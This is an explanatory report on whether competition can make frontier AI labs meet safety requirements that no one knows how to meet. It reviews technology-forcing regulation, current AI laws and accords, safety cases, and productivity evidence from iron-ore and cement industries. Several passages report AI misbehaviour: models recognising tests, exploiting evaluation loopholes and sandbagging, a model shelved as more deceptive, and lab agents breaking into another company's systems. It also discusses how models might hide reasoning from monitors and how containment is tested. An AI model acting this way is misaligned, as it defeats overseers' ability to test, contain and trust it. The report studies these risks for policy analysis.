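# Can market competition make AI developers meet safety requirements that no one yet knows how to meet?

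## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Market competition is rivalry between firms for customers. Economists value it largely because it pushes firms to produce more cheaply and invent better products, and in principle it could also push them to make safer ones. How far it can do so depends on what firms know how to do. Suppose a regulator tells a factory to cut the waste from its production line by a third, and a competitor has already made the same cut. The factory can hire one of the competitor's engineers or buy the same machine, and it can weigh its waste to check whether it has succeeded. Now suppose a regulator tells a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models) to prove that a model far more capable than today's will not act against its instructions. The lab has no competitor to copy and no supplier to buy a solution from, and there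 is no agreed way to judge whether its proof is good.

The factory and the lab could face the same fine and the same threat of losing customers. Saying that the factory "already has the capability" isn't enough to explain why competition would work on it and fail on the lab, because the phrase covers several quite different situations, and competition is more likely to succeed in some than in others.

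### How competition raises performance

In *Productivity and competition* (2015), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority describes competition as a process of rivalry in which suppliers try to attract customers with lower prices, higher quality or newer products. Firms that already sell the same thing may compete day to day, as most shops do, or firms may compete for a whole market, where the one with the best new product takes most of the sales until another firm makes a better one. A handful of frontier AI labs may therefore compete harder than hundreds of bakeries, so the number of firms is a poor guide to how strongly they compete.

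The CMA distinguishes three ways in which this rivalry can raise performance. One is by making managers work harder, because serious rivals leave them no room for slack. Economists call this slack x-inefficiency, which the CMA defines as the difference between the most efficient behaviour a firm is capable of and what it actually does. This kind of pressure closes that gap but does not raise the limit of what the firm is capable of.

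Competition can also improve an industry by moving customers to better firms. Brian Albrecht, an economist writing in Works in Progress, describes this as reward and punishment. Firms that make desirable products at lower cost grow as customers switch to them, while the others improve, shrink or close. The CMA calls this market sorting, and it can raise an industry's average productivity without any single firm improving. Suppose two phone makers each hold half of a market, and one makes 10 phones per hour of labour while the other makes 20, so the average is 15. If customers switch to the better firm until it holds 80 per cent of the market, the average weighted by market share rises to 18, while the simple average of the two firms stays at 15. Economists measure that difference of 3 with the Olley-Pakes decomposition, which tests whether a market rewards its better firms. Sorting alone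 cannot raise the weighted average above the level of the best firm, which in this example is 20.

The third channel is innovation, meaning new products and new ways of making things, which the CMA considers perhaps the most important of the three. Effort and sorting improve static efficiency by getting more out of what an industry already knows, while innovation improves dynamic efficiency by adding to that knowledge. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Labour Productivity Growth in Canada* (2026), a Statistics Canada paper that reviews the literature, concludes that the evidence that competition produces static gains is generally more robust, while its effect on innovation depends more on context and is more disputed in theory. If no firm knows how to meet a safety requirement, innovation is the only one of these channels that could help.

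### Requirements, methods and two kinds of standard

A safety requirement is an obligation to keep some harm below a stated level, or to show that it will stay there. It may come from a law, a contract with a customer or a company's own published promise. Keeping the harm down and showing that it will stay down are separate tasks, and a firm may manage only one. The factory needs only a set of scales for the second task, but the lab would need to know both how to make its model behave safely and how to show this to someone with good reason to doubt it.

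A method is a technique that reliably produces the required result and whose success somebody can check. A firm's capability is the knowledge, staff, equipment and routines that let it carry out a method or find one. (This report calls what an AI model can do "model capability".) One often exists without the other. For example, a small chemical works may lack the staff to run a pollution control that every large plant uses, while a research laboratory may have excellent staff and plenty of money but no method.

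Regulators can dictate the equipment a firm must use, or they can set a limit and let the firm choose the equipment. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), an American study of vehicle pollution rules, calls the first kind of rule a technology-based standard and the second a performance-based standard. Regulators can hardly dictate equipment that does not exist, so a requirement that no one yet knows how to meet has to specify a result instead.

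Standards also differ in when they take effect. A technology-following standard takes effect only after someone has shown that a method works at acceptable cost, so firms have no obligation under it until then. *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009) describes how California's early car-emission rules followed this approach. The state required no control device until regulators had certified two, so that the first inventor would not have a monopoly.

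A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement stricter than any method in commercial use can meet when lawmakers set it. It usually takes effect some years later, whether or not anyone has found a way to meet it. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate-science panel, gives refrigerators as an example. The regulator requires an efficiency slightly beyond what present technology can reach, and announces that the requirement will take effect only after a number of years.

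Writers disagree about how developed the technology must be when such a standard is set. The National Research Council's definition allows the technology to be unspecified and not yet developed for wide commercial use, but assumes that someone has shown it to be feasible in an experiment or pilot project. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, uses the term for laws that set limits for which no technology exists when they pass. Companies can bring a working prototype to market with engineering, money and time, but they need a discovery to produce something that nobody has ever seen work. A government's success in ordering the first therefore doesn't show that ordering the second will go as well.

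An agency can also change from one kind of standard to the other. Congress created the US car-safety regulator in 1966 with the power to force the development of new safety technology. Mashaw and Harfst, who trace the regulator's legal history, find that in the last two decades it has largely required diffusion instead, meaning the spread of existing technology to more vehicles.

### What "already have the capability" can mean

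In its narrowest sense, the phrase means that the firm already has the method but does not use it. For example, the engineers know how to guard a machine, but nobody fits the guard because it slows the line. This is x-inefficiency applied to safety instead of output, and pressure only has to change the managers' minds. Competition can do that, but only if it favours fitting the guard, which is a large proviso. If customers care about price alone, competition gives the managers a reason to leave the guard off.

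More loosely, the phrase can mean that someone in the economy has the method and the firm can buy or copy it. The waste-cutting factory is in this position. So are firms under the kind of law that Johnson describes, which lets them develop their own device or, once someone else has developed one, license it. Competition still has a good chance of working here, though there are more obstacles. Patents and secrecy can make the method harder to get, and a firm may lack the staff to understand what it has bought. Some firms will fail to learn the method and lose their customers to firms that did, which improves the industry as a whole.

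The loosest reading is that no one has the method, but research could plausibly find it. Calling this plausible requires some evidence, such as a working bench prototype or a solution to a closely related problem. The cautious definition of technology forcing fits this situation well. Whether competition helps in this case depends on whether the likely reward covers the cost of the search, whether there is enough time, and how much of the reward the finder can keep. The CMA acknowledges a tension on this last point, since firms innovate partly to escape their rivals and partly for profits that their rivals have not yet competed away. More rivalry may therefore increase or reduce research.

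There is a fourth case, outside the three readings, in which no one knows whether research can find a method. This differs from knowing that no method exists. Physics rules out a perpetual-motion machine, so a government that made one a condition of doing business would be banning the business. In the fourth case, no one knows when the rule passes whether it will turn out to be such a ban, a standard the industry meets in five years, or one that takes fifty. The order to the frontier lab looks most like this case.

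Competition can still fund more attempts in the fourth case, which has some value, but it cannot guarantee that any of them will succeed. *Technology-forcing policies* (Kohler, Whitmarsh, Michie and colleagues, 2008) quotes the policy scholars David Gerard and Lester Lave: "it is not possible to force invention". The paper also warns that a forcing rule may narrow the search and lock an industry into an inferior technology. That danger is presumably greatest where nobody knows which line of research will succeed, because a firm with a deadline has good reason to pick the one that will yield something presentable in time.

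The answer therefore depends on how the question is read. If the firm already has the method, pressure in the right direction should be nearly enough. If the method exists elsewhere, the firm must also be able to learn to use it. If research could plausibly find the method, the outcome depends on rewards and time. In the fourth case, it depends partly on facts about the world that pressure can't change. A requirement can move from one situation to another as knowledge grows, and a single law may contain requirements of several kinds. For example, any lab can file a safety plan, but it may not be able to vouch for a future model.

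### Four conditions

A firm may know how to meet a safety requirement and still have no reason to do so. Research on environmental regulation has produced long lists of other conditions that matter. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from the American think tank ITIF, sets out twelve and advises policymakers to find out whether the ones they cannot control favour an innovative response. For competition and safety requirements, four conditions cover most of what matters. Someone must gain from meeting the requirement, a method must be within reach, it must be possible to check success, and failure must have a credible consequence. Competition needs these conditions to make developers meet the requirement. A method might still be found without competition, by luck or because a university scientist found the problem interesting.

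The gain can go to a firm other than the one under the obligation, such as an outside supplier that hopes to sell a safety device to the whole industry, or a rival that can already comply and would like to see the others struggle. Customers offer little gain when the harm is external, meaning that it falls on people who are neither the firm nor its customers. The buyer of a dirty car, for example, breathes only a little of its exhaust and so has little reason to pay for a cleaner one. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines technology forcing as a way to make producers bear external costs. On that view, the regulator creates a gain that customers would not have offered.

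The three readings and the fourth case differ in the extent to which a method is within reach, which depends partly on timing. A method that is fifteen years away is out of reach for a firm with a three-year deadline.

A method by definition allows checking, but the check also has to be available to someone outside the firm when that person decides whether to buy or license the product. Johnson reports that the historian Lee Vinsel prefers to call technology-forcing rules "performance standards" because they set a testing protocol along with the criterion. Without the protocol, a customer cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one that is well advertised, and competition will reward whichever is cheaper to produce. The factory's waste is weighed every evening, but a claim that a model will never do a certain thing is much harder to test, because a long run of good behaviour fits both a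 safe model and an unsafe one that has not yet met a situation that triggers the unsafe behaviour.

The consequence of failure influences firms only if they believe it will be imposed. *Regulator credibility* (Kohler and colleagues, 2008) reports Gerard and Lave's suggestion that one American carmaker may have held back from emissions research because it expected the regulator not to enforce the law. Firms are most likely to believe in the consequence when at least one of them can comply, because the regulator can then punish the others while the public can still buy the product. If no firm can comply, the regulator has to either close the industry or give way. Firms can foresee that choice, and a firm that expects the government to give way has little reason to spend money looking for a way to comply.

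## What AI labs are required to do and which methods are missing

As of December 2026, the laws that bind frontier AI labs mostly require them to publish a plan for managing severe risks and to report what goes wrong. Requirements that a lab show its model is safe appear mainly in voluntary promises and in proposals that have not become law. Lawmakers have therefore largely avoided the choice between closing the industry and giving way, which a regulator faces only if it demands something no firm can do.

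### The binding laws

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders. The evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, so this duty depends on the best existing practice, not on a fixed level of safety.

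The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised European standards, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. Until standards exist for general-purpose models, companies can rely on a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Under the code, they write their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and go ahead only if they judge that the model meets them. OpenAI (2026) named this code and California's law when it announced a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets its legal duties. The framework also cites ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI work within an organisation. A management standard can specify who reviews a test result, but not which test would show that a model will keep to its instructions. Europe's standards bodies could include such a test in a standard once someone had invented it.

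In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a Paypers news report comparing the state laws, are that labs maintain and publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting the law into practice, explains why California chose this design. Regulating too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but regulating too late may leave the public exposed. The state therefore lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

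New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect the same day, has similar requirements and adds annual independent audits. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, dates the first of these audits to 2028. An auditor can confirm that a lab ran the tests it promised to run, but knows no more than the lab does about the scientific question of whether they were the right tests.

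AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from an American think tank, groups all three state laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The autumn's news was more about how these laws are administered than what they contain. New York opened a registration portal and founded a university centre to evaluate advanced models and help a new state office, DIGIT, review the companies' frameworks. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for further laws, including safety and security standards. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory audits, testing before release and powers to shut down a dangerous system, but Tam notes that none of these bills has passed.

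### The voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all three.

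One sentence in the Accord is more ambitious than anything in the state laws. It says each company must "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Taken literally, this is a promise about results. However, Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it names no common auditor and no single way of testing. The companies have agreed to meet and work out standards later. For now, each can choose its own auditor and agree with that auditor on what to test.

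The day before, OpenAI had proposed a more detailed procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A lab would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on them. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), but the debate about applying them to frontier AI is still young. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of model capability.

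The proposed document has to explain how the lab trains the model to behave as intended, contains it during training, and monitors what it does. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's Chinese news account of the post, describes the procedure. The lab searches its training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. It keeps tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically. Once the training team has written its case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run.

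All of this is feasible, and most of it would probably help. It does not tell the chief scientist what evidence should be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, comments in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI doesn't fully know how to make such a case "because no one knows how". He thinks the full list would be a great improvement on current practice and still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI has been fairly open about the gap. By November it had brought safety cases into use, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during research the company relies heavily on security and isolation, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". (Alignment here means training a model to act as its developers intend.)

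A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 calls for a much stricter rule, a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement has no legal force, but of the texts discussed here, it is the clearest call to wait because the method is missing.

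### Sorting the duties by method

The table sorts the main duties by how much anyone knows about fulfilling them. "Model weights" are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model.

| State of the method | Duty and wording | Who checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known procedure | Maintain and publish a safety framework (California, New York, Illinois) | State bodies; in New York, DIGIT and the new university centre | An agreed measure of whether a framework is good enough |
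| Known procedure | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | State offices | A way to learn of incidents that the lab itself fails to notice |
| Known procedure | Undergo an annual independent compliance audit from 2028 (Illinois) | Outside auditors | Technical standards for judging the model as well as the paperwork |
| Partial methods | Resist misuse: assess and reduce systemic risks (EU AI Act); monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats (the Accord) | The EU's AI Office; an auditor of the company's choice | Assurance against attacks that nobody has tried yet |
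| Partial methods | Protect model weights: adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware (EU AI Act) | The EU's AI Office | A test that shows the weights would survive an attack by a capable state |
| No accepted method | Keep to authorised goals: ensure that models do not "access technical systems in unintended ways" (the Accord, in The Western Journal) | An internal team and an auditor of the company's choice | A technique that shows how a highly capable model will act in situations nobody has tested |
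| No accepted method | Know that tests reveal true behaviour: evaluate by state-of-the-art protocols (EU AI Act); track whether the model recognises tests (OpenAI's guidelines, in Bu) | The EU's AI Office; OpenAI's senior reviewers | A way to rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test |

The known procedures are easy to copy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, finds the same parts in several labs' policies, including evaluations before and after release and conditions for halting development. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025, so a lab writing its first can work from theirs.

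Preventing misuse is harder, but labs have some partial methods. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that they would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, which can make misuse slower and less reliable. A lab can measure part of this effect by paying people to try to break the safeguards. Labs cannot test their protection of model weights against a state's intelligence service in the same way, because the service will not take part. A lab that has never detected a theft may have stopped every attempt or missed one.

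For the last group, the labs' own documents are the best evidence that a method is missing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) separated risks that the company had mature evaluations for, such as help with biological and chemical weapons, from risks whose evaluations it was still developing. The second set included sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and the undermining of safeguards. More than a year later, the company let some staff use a model it had trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new evaluations from those failures and restored limited use. This approach is sensible, but it works only if the early failures are mild enough to recover from.

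In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to examine its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the plans of one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months. Apollo has split the question of whether a model might secretly work against its developers into four claims it can look for evidence on: training gave the model no incentive to do so, strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, the model has not attempted it during internal use, and anyone monitoring the model could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because clean tests and a clean record of internal use would mean much less if a model could hide its reasoning. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess, and that list may be the most useful part of its reports.

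### Whether tests can certify a model

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that running more tests can't close this gap for deep learning, the technique behind all current frontier models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a score. According to the paper, a benchmark can certify a technology only if a causal theory connects the results to what will happen later.

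A theory can guide the choice of test cases and justify conclusions about cases outside the test. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, engineers can conclude that it will also protect them at 30 km/h, because Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) implies that a gentler deceleration produces a smaller force. Drug trials rely on theory in a similar way. If the right dose is a fixed amount per kilogram of body weight, researchers know that they should recruit patients of different weights, and doctors can apply the results to future patients of similar weight.

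A deep-learning model also follows a formula, but the formula contains billions of weights set during training, and nobody chose what each of them should represent. The model may therefore rely on a coincidence in its data. The paper gives the example of a regulator testing a talking toy for children with dangerous requests, such as one for help in building a bomb, and harmless ones, such as one for a cake recipe. The toy responds correctly to all of them, but it may have recognised the dangerous requests only because they all contained the word "help". If so, it will comply with a request for bomb-making instructions that leaves the word out. The paper also cites real models with comparable faults, including one that labelled every picture of sport as tennis.

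They don't expect mathematical proof to become a general way of certifying frontier models soon. Even proving that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever anyone types into it, is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems that no one knows how to solve efficiently in every case. This result shows only that the worst cases are hard, so someone might still be able to prove a narrower property of a particular model.

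The comparison with medicine somewhat overstates how well scientists understand drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and the paper acknowledges that approved drugs have side effects for unknown reasons. Much of the strength of a drug trial comes from sampling, because the patients in it resemble those who will take the drug later. Sampling can tell us something about AI models too. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. That may be good enough for a recipe app, but a model that people use a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day, which is far too often if one failure could be a disaster.

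This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. This seems a more serious obstacle than the lack of a causal theory. Without a theory, a regulator could still estimate how often a model fails by running enough well-chosen tests, as long as the model behaved the same way in them as in real use.

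Benchmarks are still useful for finding faults. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor. A bad result like this is a good reason to hold a model back, and a much stronger one than a good result would be for releasing it.

### The reply from safety cases and process duties

*Beyond Benchmarks* is about certifying a model in advance, which some regulation does not require. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the idea that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Benchmark scores can be just one part of that explanation. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use, which differ in how much understanding of the model they require.

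A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. This argument requires good evidence about the model's abilities but no theory of its goals, so it works well for weak models. It stops working as models become more capable, and sandbagging could undermine the evidence sooner.

Alternatively, the developer can argue that the model could do harm but that the developer's controls would stop it. This argument relies on evidence about the barriers around the model, and engineers understand computer networks far better than neural networks. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and directly tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. However, passing such a test is only evidence that the barriers would hold against attackers no more capable than those in the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of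 another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI afterward concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

The developer might instead argue that the model is trustworthy and would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. This is the claim that developers have no accepted method for establishing. The last kind of argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers, so someone must first show that those advisers are trustworthy.

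The reply therefore works for part of the problem. A lab can make a reasonable safety case without a causal theory of its model as long as the model is weak or the lab's barriers are strong enough to contain it. Process duties can help in both cases by making the lab write down its argument and show it to someone looking for mistakes. They can't supply evidence that a model is trustworthy, which the lab needs once its models can defeat its barriers. Stanovsky and colleagues also recommend a process. They would require a person to approve what a deep-learning system does in high-risk uses, and would accept clear warnings in low-risk ones. That rule needs no new science, but it would effectively bar such systems from acting on their own in high-risk work, and AI agents that work for hours without supervision are among the products labs most want to sell.

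### How many duties demand an unknown method

On a plain reading, none of the three state laws requires a developer to prove that its model is safe. A lab can comply by publishing its framework, following it and reporting incidents on time, even if it admits in the framework that nobody knows how to verify a model's goals. These laws, like most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, are closer to accounting rules than to technology-forcing standards.

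The possible exception is the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, because the code of practice counts loss of human control among them. If the European Commission insisted on evidence that a highly capable model would remain under control, no lab could provide it. If the Commission accepts the best available tests and safeguards, a lab can comply while the risk remains. The references to the state of the art and companies' power to write their own criteria both suggest the milder reading. No binding duty therefore clearly requires an unknown method, though this one could, depending on how it is enforced.

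California's law can also impose a stricter duty less directly, because it penalises a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which can turn a bold promise into an obligation. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the labs' policies as they stood in 2025, quotes Anthropic's commitment to write an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy and dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Whatever its reasons, a law that enforces companies' own commitments gives every company a motive to promise only what it already knows how to do.

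Some proposals would demand more. In late 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would require testing, published safety plans and regular reviews by outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that to block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that it could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future that killed or badly hurt over 50 people or caused losses above $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Because the government would bear the burden of proof, a developer could sell a model even if nobody could tell whether it was safe.

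OpenAI's leaders have instead suggested that labs should have to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A lab that could not tell whether its model was safe would then have to stop at the limit. This would be a technology-forcing standard in the full sense, but OpenAI has left open who would enforce it. It also suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, to help set the limits. Its chief scientist acknowledges that labs can hardly compare their perplexity scores, so the industry would need to agree on how to tell when the requirement applied, as well as find a way to meet it.

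## How competition raises productivity when the better method is known

A frontier lab can meet some of its duties by copying procedures from other labs, but others need a method that nobody has. Economists have good evidence on how competition affects firms that already know a better way of working or can copy one. Most of this evidence is about productivity, which is how much a firm produces from a given amount of labour, materials and equipment. In the best-documented case, a group of iron mines doubled their output per hour of work within a few years without any major new technology.

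### The iron mines of the Great Lakes

For nearly a century, mines in the United States and Canada supplied the steelworks around the Great Lakes without foreign competition. Iron ore is cheap and heavy, so shipping costs can determine which mines sell it. In 1994, it cost $6.50 to ship a ton of ore from Brazil to Europe and $24.35 to ship it to Chicago. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) compares the protection these shipping costs gave to a high tariff.

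It failed in the early 1980s, when steelmaking slumped on both sides of the Atlantic. The price that Brazilian mines could get in Europe fell by more than a quarter, which made Chicago a more attractive market. Brazilian pellets (small balls of processed ore) would have cost over 20 per cent more in Chicago than local ones in the late 1970s, but over 20 per cent less a few years later. Minnesota's mines had already lost about half of their output to the slump and now faced losing the rest to Brazil. The owners temporarily closed every mine in the state while they considered shutting it for good.

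Output per hour had shown little trend during the 1970s. By 1987, Minnesota's pellet mines were producing more than twice as much per hour as in 1980. Canadian mines also doubled their output per hour during the 1980s, and by the middle of the decade they were producing nearly 60 per cent more ore with the same amount of materials. The Brazilian threat receded as productivity rose.

Schmitz attributes most of the gain to changes in work rules. The old rules kept production and repair strictly separate, so a machine operator could not replace a fuse, tighten a bolt or help the repair crew. Repair workers were divided into almost 30 job categories and could do only the tasks in their own, so a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could have done. Repair crews made up about half the workforce at many mines.

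During the crisis, the mines merged job categories and let operators do simple repairs. Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that it could cut two repair jobs for every five operators who looked after their own machines. Repair work there fell from 50–55 per cent of all hours to about 28 per cent. Minntac also had drivers change shifts at their trucks. Previously, trucks had stood idle, perhaps for half an hour, while a van took one driver back to a fixed meeting point and fetched the next.

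Shorter stoppages also explain why the mines used materials and equipment better. The furnaces that bake the pellets run at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and operators leave them on during short breakdowns elsewhere, so the furnaces burn fuel even when the mine is producing nothing.

Schmitz also presents evidence against new technology as the explanation for the gains. The mines improved their blasting and began to dispatch trucks by computer, but they spent less on new equipment, relative to output, than ever before. Australia and Brazil, the world's leading producers, made very small gains in output per worker during the decade, although they would presumably have shared in any general advance. The American steel industry adopted far more new technology than the mines, but its output per hour rose by 63 per cent, compared with 103 per cent in iron ore. The industry also did not improve mainly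 by closing its worst mines. In Minnesota, closures never accounted for more than 7 per cent of the gain since 1980, and improvements inside the mines that stayed open never for less than 73 per cent.

The Australian mine Robe River was not in crisis when its new owners abruptly abolished similar work rules in July 1986, against resistance from the union and the regional government. Production rose by about 75 per cent over the next five years and output per worker tripled. This strengthens the case that the rules had been holding mines back. It also shows that a determined owner could remove them without foreign competition.

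It is harder to explain why the American mines kept such wasteful rules for so long. Schmitz considers whether workers were in effect trading income for an easier day, but this would not explain why they also left expensive machines idle, which benefited nobody. He suggests that managers, repair crews and other workers may have been unable to agree on how to divide the savings or to trust each other to keep a deal. In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2017) later modeled formally how competition could have raised productivity in an industry where firms and unions shared the profits.

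Competition between local mines could not solve the problem because they all worked under much the same terms, so the pressure had to come from a producer not bound by those terms. When Inland Steel opened a new Minnesota mine in the late 1970s, for example, it had essentially the same union contract and paid the same taxes as the others.

Schmitz is less convincing when he extends the argument to American railways, which kept their restrictive rules after deregulation. He infers from this that competition there cannot have increased much. If we measure pressure by how firms respond to it, we will never find a case where strong pressure failed. The iron-ore study avoids this problem because the price of Brazilian ore measures the threat separately from the mines' response.

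### Cement and shipping

*Competition and Productivity* (Holmes and Schmitz, 2010) reviews the wider evidence on whether and how competition makes firms more productive. Cement is the closest parallel to iron ore. In 1984, Japanese cement arrived in southern California at about $32 a ton, while local factories charged nearly $60. *Does Foreign Competition Spur Productivity?* (Dunne, Klimek and Schmitz, 2010), a preliminary draft, finds that the American industry's total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) had fallen by over 10 per cent since the late 1950s, then rose by about 35 per cent between the mid-1980s and 1996.

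In a collection of union contracts from 96 cement plants, 81 of the 84 plants with contracts from 1966 to 1984 had promised that nobody would lose a job because of new machinery or production methods. After 1984, only 4 of 18 still made this promise. Canadian plants had looser rules to begin with and changed them less, and their productivity grew more slowly in the 1980s. As in the iron mines, most of the improvement happened inside existing plants.

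American cement makers also had better practice to copy. By 1975, Japanese plants were producing 2.2 times as much per worker. When American cement workers visited German plants in 1980, they noticed that almost anyone would help to fix a breakdown. (They preferred the American system.)

The evidence that competition caused the change is weaker here than in iron ore, because plants far from any port improved about as much as those close to one. Dunne and colleagues argue that this happened because imports broke the small national union, which allowed managers everywhere to drop the rules. They accept that the political climate under President Reagan, when many unions came under pressure, also contributed.

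Competition can also change which technology an industry uses. Schmitz and Holmes, in *Competition at Work*, find that monopolies in American water transport kept prices high and led to the use of inefficient technologies. Competition from the railways weakened the monopolies, and both problems became less common. Here too, the better technology was already known.

### Better plants or a better mix of plants

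To tell market sorting from improvement inside plants, economists use the Olley-Pakes decomposition, which compares an industry's share-weighted productivity with its simple average. It comes from Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, and can be written as:

P = p̄ + Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(pᵢ − p̄)

P is the share-weighted productivity and p̄ is the simple average. For each plant i, sᵢ is its share and pᵢ is its productivity, while s̄ is the average share. Σ means summing over all plants. Economists call this sum the covariance term, and it is positive when more productive plants tend to have larger shares.

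Suppose an industry has three plants, and customers move from the worst to the best:

| | Output per hour | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Plant B | 20 | 30% | 30% |
| Plant C | 30 | 20% | 50% |
| Simple average (p̄) | | 20 | 20 |
| Covariance term | | −3 | +3 |
| Share-weighted productivity (P) | | 17 | 23 |

Before the switch, plant A's share is 17 percentage points above the average of one third and its output per hour is 10 below the average of 20, so it contributes about −1.7 to the covariance term. Plant B contributes nothing because its output per hour is average, and plant C contributes about −1.3. After the switch, the contributions of plants A and C become positive. The industry's productivity rises by 35 per cent, although every plant works as it did before.

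The industry could also have reached 23 if each plant had raised its output by 6 units per hour and none had gained or lost customers. The simple average would then have risen to 26, and the covariance term would have stayed at −3. Someone who saw only the industry total could not tell which of the two had happened.

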